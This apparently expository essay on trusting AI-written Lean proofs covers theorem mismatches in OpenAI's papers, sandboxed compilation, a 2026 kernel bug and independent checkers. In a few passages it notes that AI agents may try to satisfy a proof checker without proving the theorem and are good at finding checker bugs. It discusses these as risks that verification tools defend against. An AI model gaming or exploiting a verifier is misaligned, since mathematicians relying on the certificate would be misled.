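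Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The *multiplicity* of a local ring is a whole number that measures roughly how badly a geometric shape is pinched or crossed at a point. The conjecture is that multiplicity cannot go down when one passes to a larger ring related to the first in a certain well-behaved way. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that impressive, but it is not Lech's conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

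OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were incomplete. Still, readers can easily take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean "a machine has checked this paper". For Lech's conjecture, the Lean code adds little evidence that the proof is correct. One line in each paper naming the result that the code proves would remove most of the confusion.

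A missing theorem is also the easiest kind of mismatch to spot. The figure of 38 is a poor guide to how many other statements look like the main theorem but lack a condition, such as the statement about a two-dimensional complex that Shen and colleagues examined.

### Compiling 13 million lines

Checking a Lean proof means compiling it, and compiling Lean code can run other programs, so in theory AI-generated code could delete all of a user's files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of his computer.

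His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

This check was useful because the public previously had only Anthropic's word that the code compiled. But it ran on a machine that Anthropic provided, and few mathematicians have one like it. Anyone can in principle check a Lean proof, but the largest projects require hardware that not everyone can afford.

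Checking is becoming faster and easier, though. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that exports a finished project and has the kernel recheck it inside a sandbox. One of the newer kernels can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

A project can fail to compile even if its theorem is true, for example because it uses the wrong version of Lean. It can also compile with parts of the proof missing, because Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for them.

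### Matching the proof to the statement

To answer the third question, a reader has to confirm that the kernel accepted the same statement she read and that the proof assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. The command `#print axioms` shows which axioms the proof uses, but not whether a symbol has been redefined, as in Loreaux's joke.

Comparator and SafeVerify automate this step by checking the finished project against a trusted file that contains the statement without its proof. They are needed partly because an AI agent may try to satisfy a checker without proving the theorem.

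The trusted file can itself be the wrong one. OpenAI's Lean file for the Lech paper is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`, so it was presumably meant for a check of this kind. The project could pass that check, and the result would still be Corollary 5.4.

### Statements that others published first

This kind of comparison is most convincing when someone else wrote the trusted statement before the proof existed, as with the Jacobian conjecture. Statements in Formal Conjectures have been used the same way for the Hopf problem, a question in geometry, and for the blow-up of forced Navier–Stokes flow.

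The case for accepting a result without reviewing its proof is strongest when the formal statement was published before the proof. Early publication rules out a statement written to suit the proof and gives other people time to look for mistakes. Mistakes can still remain, since at least 14 of the 100 statements in the Formal Conjectures audit were unfaithful. Someone should therefore reread the statement once a proof exists, but this means reading one statement and its definitions instead of a whole project.

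A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can also be checked without Lean. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a non-zero constant. To test a proposed counterexample, one can check that the determinant is a non-zero constant and look for two points that the map sends to the same place, which would show that it has no inverse. If this calculation agrees with the Lean proof, that is good evidence that the formal statement is right too.

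The Navier–Stokes result is harder to check by other means. The equations describe how a fluid moves, and a solution *blows up* if an initially smooth flow stops being smooth after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-verified proof that this can happen to a fluid under an outside force. According to *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science (Torres, 2026), 10,000 agents working in parallel produced the proof in 88 hours.

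There is a million-dollar prize for settling whether the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible, but only through a controversial loophole. The official problem description allows an outside force, while many mathematicians presumably care most about the case without one. As in the argument over what Erdős meant by "density", everyone can agree on what the formal statement means and still disagree about whether it is the question that mattered.

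### The kernel bug of July 2026

The kernel, which the discussion so far has treated as reliable, accepted a false proof in July 2026, as de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

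The kernel omitted a check when handling one complicated kind of definition. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Someone writing Lean in the usual way could not have triggered the bug by accident, because an earlier stage of the program makes the same check. De Moura stresses that the fault was in the code, not in the logic it implements.

More worrying, the disproof also passed a second kernel, nanoda. A different person wrote nanoda in a different programming language, so it would probably not share a mistake in Lean's kernel. It had the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug by the time Gopinathan filed his report.

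In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who has worked on proof assistants for decades, is pessimistic about independent checkers. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura answers that the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, which is much harder to arrange than one bug. This seems right, provided that users keep both programs up to date and the programs are actually independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Using several AI judges has the same weakness if they share a misreading.

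Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof that it is *consistent*, meaning that it can never accept a proof of `False` as long as a certain version of set theory is free of contradictions. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

The consistency proof excludes programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but the compiler that turns this code into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The compilers for the two languages are very unlikely to have the same bug.

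In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people turned to con-leche when Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the fear of cheating, he writes that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, but that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one in Lean unless explicitly told to.

For someone who uses several current kernels, a faulty kernel is probably now a much smaller risk than a faulty statement. Developers can fix a kernel bug once for everybody, but each new statement needs its own check.

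### The Navier–Stokes theorem and the Navier–Stokes paper

A theorem can be true even if the paper that announces it contains a bad argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how easily a Lean proof can hide this. They take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the true claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately flawed proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the roots corrected, so the theorem had a certificate although the argument that the user had supplied was wrong.

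Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. One concerns a step in which the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative of a periodic function in a fixed direction. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the size of the largest derivative of F up to order m. The two versions of the step are:

```
paper:   ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:    ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

The Lean project never proves the paper's version, which is stronger because it requires information about fewer derivatives of F. Other estimates in the project also require the extra derivative.

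The stronger version still looks right. A smooth periodic function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation multiplies each wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 derivatives of bounded size, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. After both steps, each wave has size at most about 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate, which requires one more derivative but is evidently good enough for the final theorem. The Lean project has therefore not checked the paper's estimate, but the mismatch is no reason to think the estimate is false.

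In a second example, the paper bounds the effect of the fluid's pressure by citing a known theorem about certain operators on functions. The Lean proof uses a different method, which needs only a simpler case of that theorem, and gives a different bound that is hard to compare with the paper's.

One would expect this from an agent whose task is to produce a valid proof. If a step in the paper is wrong or awkward to write in Lean, the agent can prove the same theorem another way. OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. That is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but it would mislead a reader who takes it to include every lemma.

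Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", which concedes what matters most to anyone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, also lists forced Navier–Stokes blow-up among formalised theorems.

A mathematician who wants to cite the blow-up theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided the answers to Buzzard's questions are satisfactory. But if she wants to use the estimate with four derivatives, or to learn the method from the paper, she needs a referee's report, as she would for any other paper. She could also ask an agent to formalise the estimate separately.

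An AI system could also write a new paper from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation from Lean back into prose. That is true, but the new paper would at least start from an argument known to be valid.

### A theorem about all possible texts

Bastounis and colleagues also prove, much more generally, that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They describe the task as "harder than any computational problem".

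The proof rests on an invented textbook. Its author has a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. She picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. She then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity holds for every number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ does not exist, so neither does r, and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to detect this and refuse to translate. They prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no program can always tell whether nₑ exists. Even a program given the answers to the *halting problem*, the classic example of a question that no computer can always answer, would fail on some polynomials. More elaborate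 versions of the example get harder without limit.

The theorem is about a single method that has to work for every text. It does not follow that any particular text is hard. Bastounis and colleagues' own example is

p(n, x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − n,

where one can see at once that x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so that nₑ does not exist. Whether a given formal statement of Navier–Stokes blow-up is faithful is likewise a question about one finite piece of code. People can read it, test it and argue about it, and the theorem gives no estimate of how hard that is.

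The argument is also not a reason to distrust AI translation in particular. Unless people can solve problems that no computer can, the same limit applies to human translators. Yet people have translated a great deal of mathematics into Lean, and experts rely on the result.

A translator also has a third option besides translating the remark and refusing. Lean can state openly that the remark depends on the existence of nₑ. Abbreviating "the equation for n has no solution" as `B n`, the choice is between these two approaches:

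```
def nₑ := sInf {n | B n}           -- becomes 0 if there is no such n
theorem … (h : ∃ n, B n) : …       -- existence is now a hypothesis
```

The first line is in the style of a flawed translation that Bastounis and colleagues present. Lean accepts it because the library defines the smallest element of an empty set as 0. The translator does not need to know whether nₑ exists to write the second line, because anyone who uses the theorem must first prove that it does. The second line also makes it easy to see what the textbook's author assumed.

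The theorem does rule out a program that would certify every translation and make human judgement unnecessary. But the case for human review rests more on what happens in practice, and Bastounis and colleagues give a good example. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Meta claimed in its paper that the agents had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

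Other members of the Lean community were equally critical of the project. Their criticism is strong evidence against leaving the review to AI judges, and it shows that experts who read individual statements can still find serious errors quickly.

### Specification, regress and use

Some doubts about machine-checked proofs are older than AI provers. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it. Nobody would do this with a long formal proof that a program works as it should. DeMillo and Lipton's case against relying on verification for AI-written mathematics rests on three worries: specification, regress and utility.

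People start with an informal idea of what they want, and the step from that idea to a formal statement cannot itself be formal. Every misformalisation is an example of this problem. The best answer to it is that the step is often much shorter in mathematics than in software. A bank's payment system may need thousands of requirements, many of which nobody has thought of yet, while Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line with a few standard definitions. This answer is weaker for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, whose definitions fill thousands of lines.

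The second worry is a regress, because a program that checks proofs must itself be checked. For example, the proof that con-leche is consistent was checked by Lean's official kernel, whose faults led Breitner to write con-leche.

No proof can end the regress of checking each checker, but it can be stopped where little doubt remains. To mislead a careful user today, a false proof would have to pass several kernels written in different programming languages. According to Breitner, developers have now entered 36 checkers in a public comparison. A human referee provides no comparable set of independent checks, and the referee's work also needs checking.

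Even if the kernels work correctly, a proof still depends on Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) compares this logic with ZFC, the set theory usually taken as the foundation of mathematics. For the comparison, ZFC is extended with the assumption that there are infinitely many *strongly inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, written in a standard formal language, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended theory. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so anyone who accepts the extended theory has no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic proves about it.

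The slides of Lean (2026) give a counterexample to the worry about utility, which is that people learn nothing from a proof nobody reads. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about the proof at the centre of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Johan Commelin's team verified it with only minor corrections and simplified it, although they did not fully understand it when they began. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is". Taylor also uses Lean to both check and improve his own research papers.

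In both cases, though, mathematicians who already cared about an argument worked on it closely, whereas probably nobody will ever read most of Claude's 13 million lines. Such a proof can still be useful to someone who needs to know whether the theorem is true. Hales, who values mathematics above all as a reliable support for science and civilisation, would presumably count that as a large benefit. Bastounis and colleagues accept that it would be good to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but point out that mathematicians mainly hoped its proof would bring new ideas.

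In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation with AI but are deeply concerned by calls to do it in a hurry. They expect that doing it badly would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. For example, a wrong definition in a widely used library would affect every later theorem that depends on it, and those theorems would still compile.

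### Whose word a reader takes

Friedman believes theorems that have passed a check in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he does not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they have not read, trusting the author, the referees and the journal. A Lean certificate is better in one respect, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, using a kernel written by a third party, without knowing or trusting whoever produced the proof. This answers much of Friedman's objection as it applies to the proof, but less of it as it applies to the statement. A reader who cannot judge the definitions of the sporadic groups still has to take a group theorist's word for them.

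Friedman takes knowledge to be the understanding that comes from trying to refute a claim and failing, so even a perfect certificate would not provide it. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. The kernel performs much of the sceptic's role by rejecting every step that does not follow. But a sceptic at a seminar can also ask whether the speaker means natural density or lower density, and the speaker has to reply. OpenAI listed only itself as author on the 722 papers, so there is no named human author to ask.
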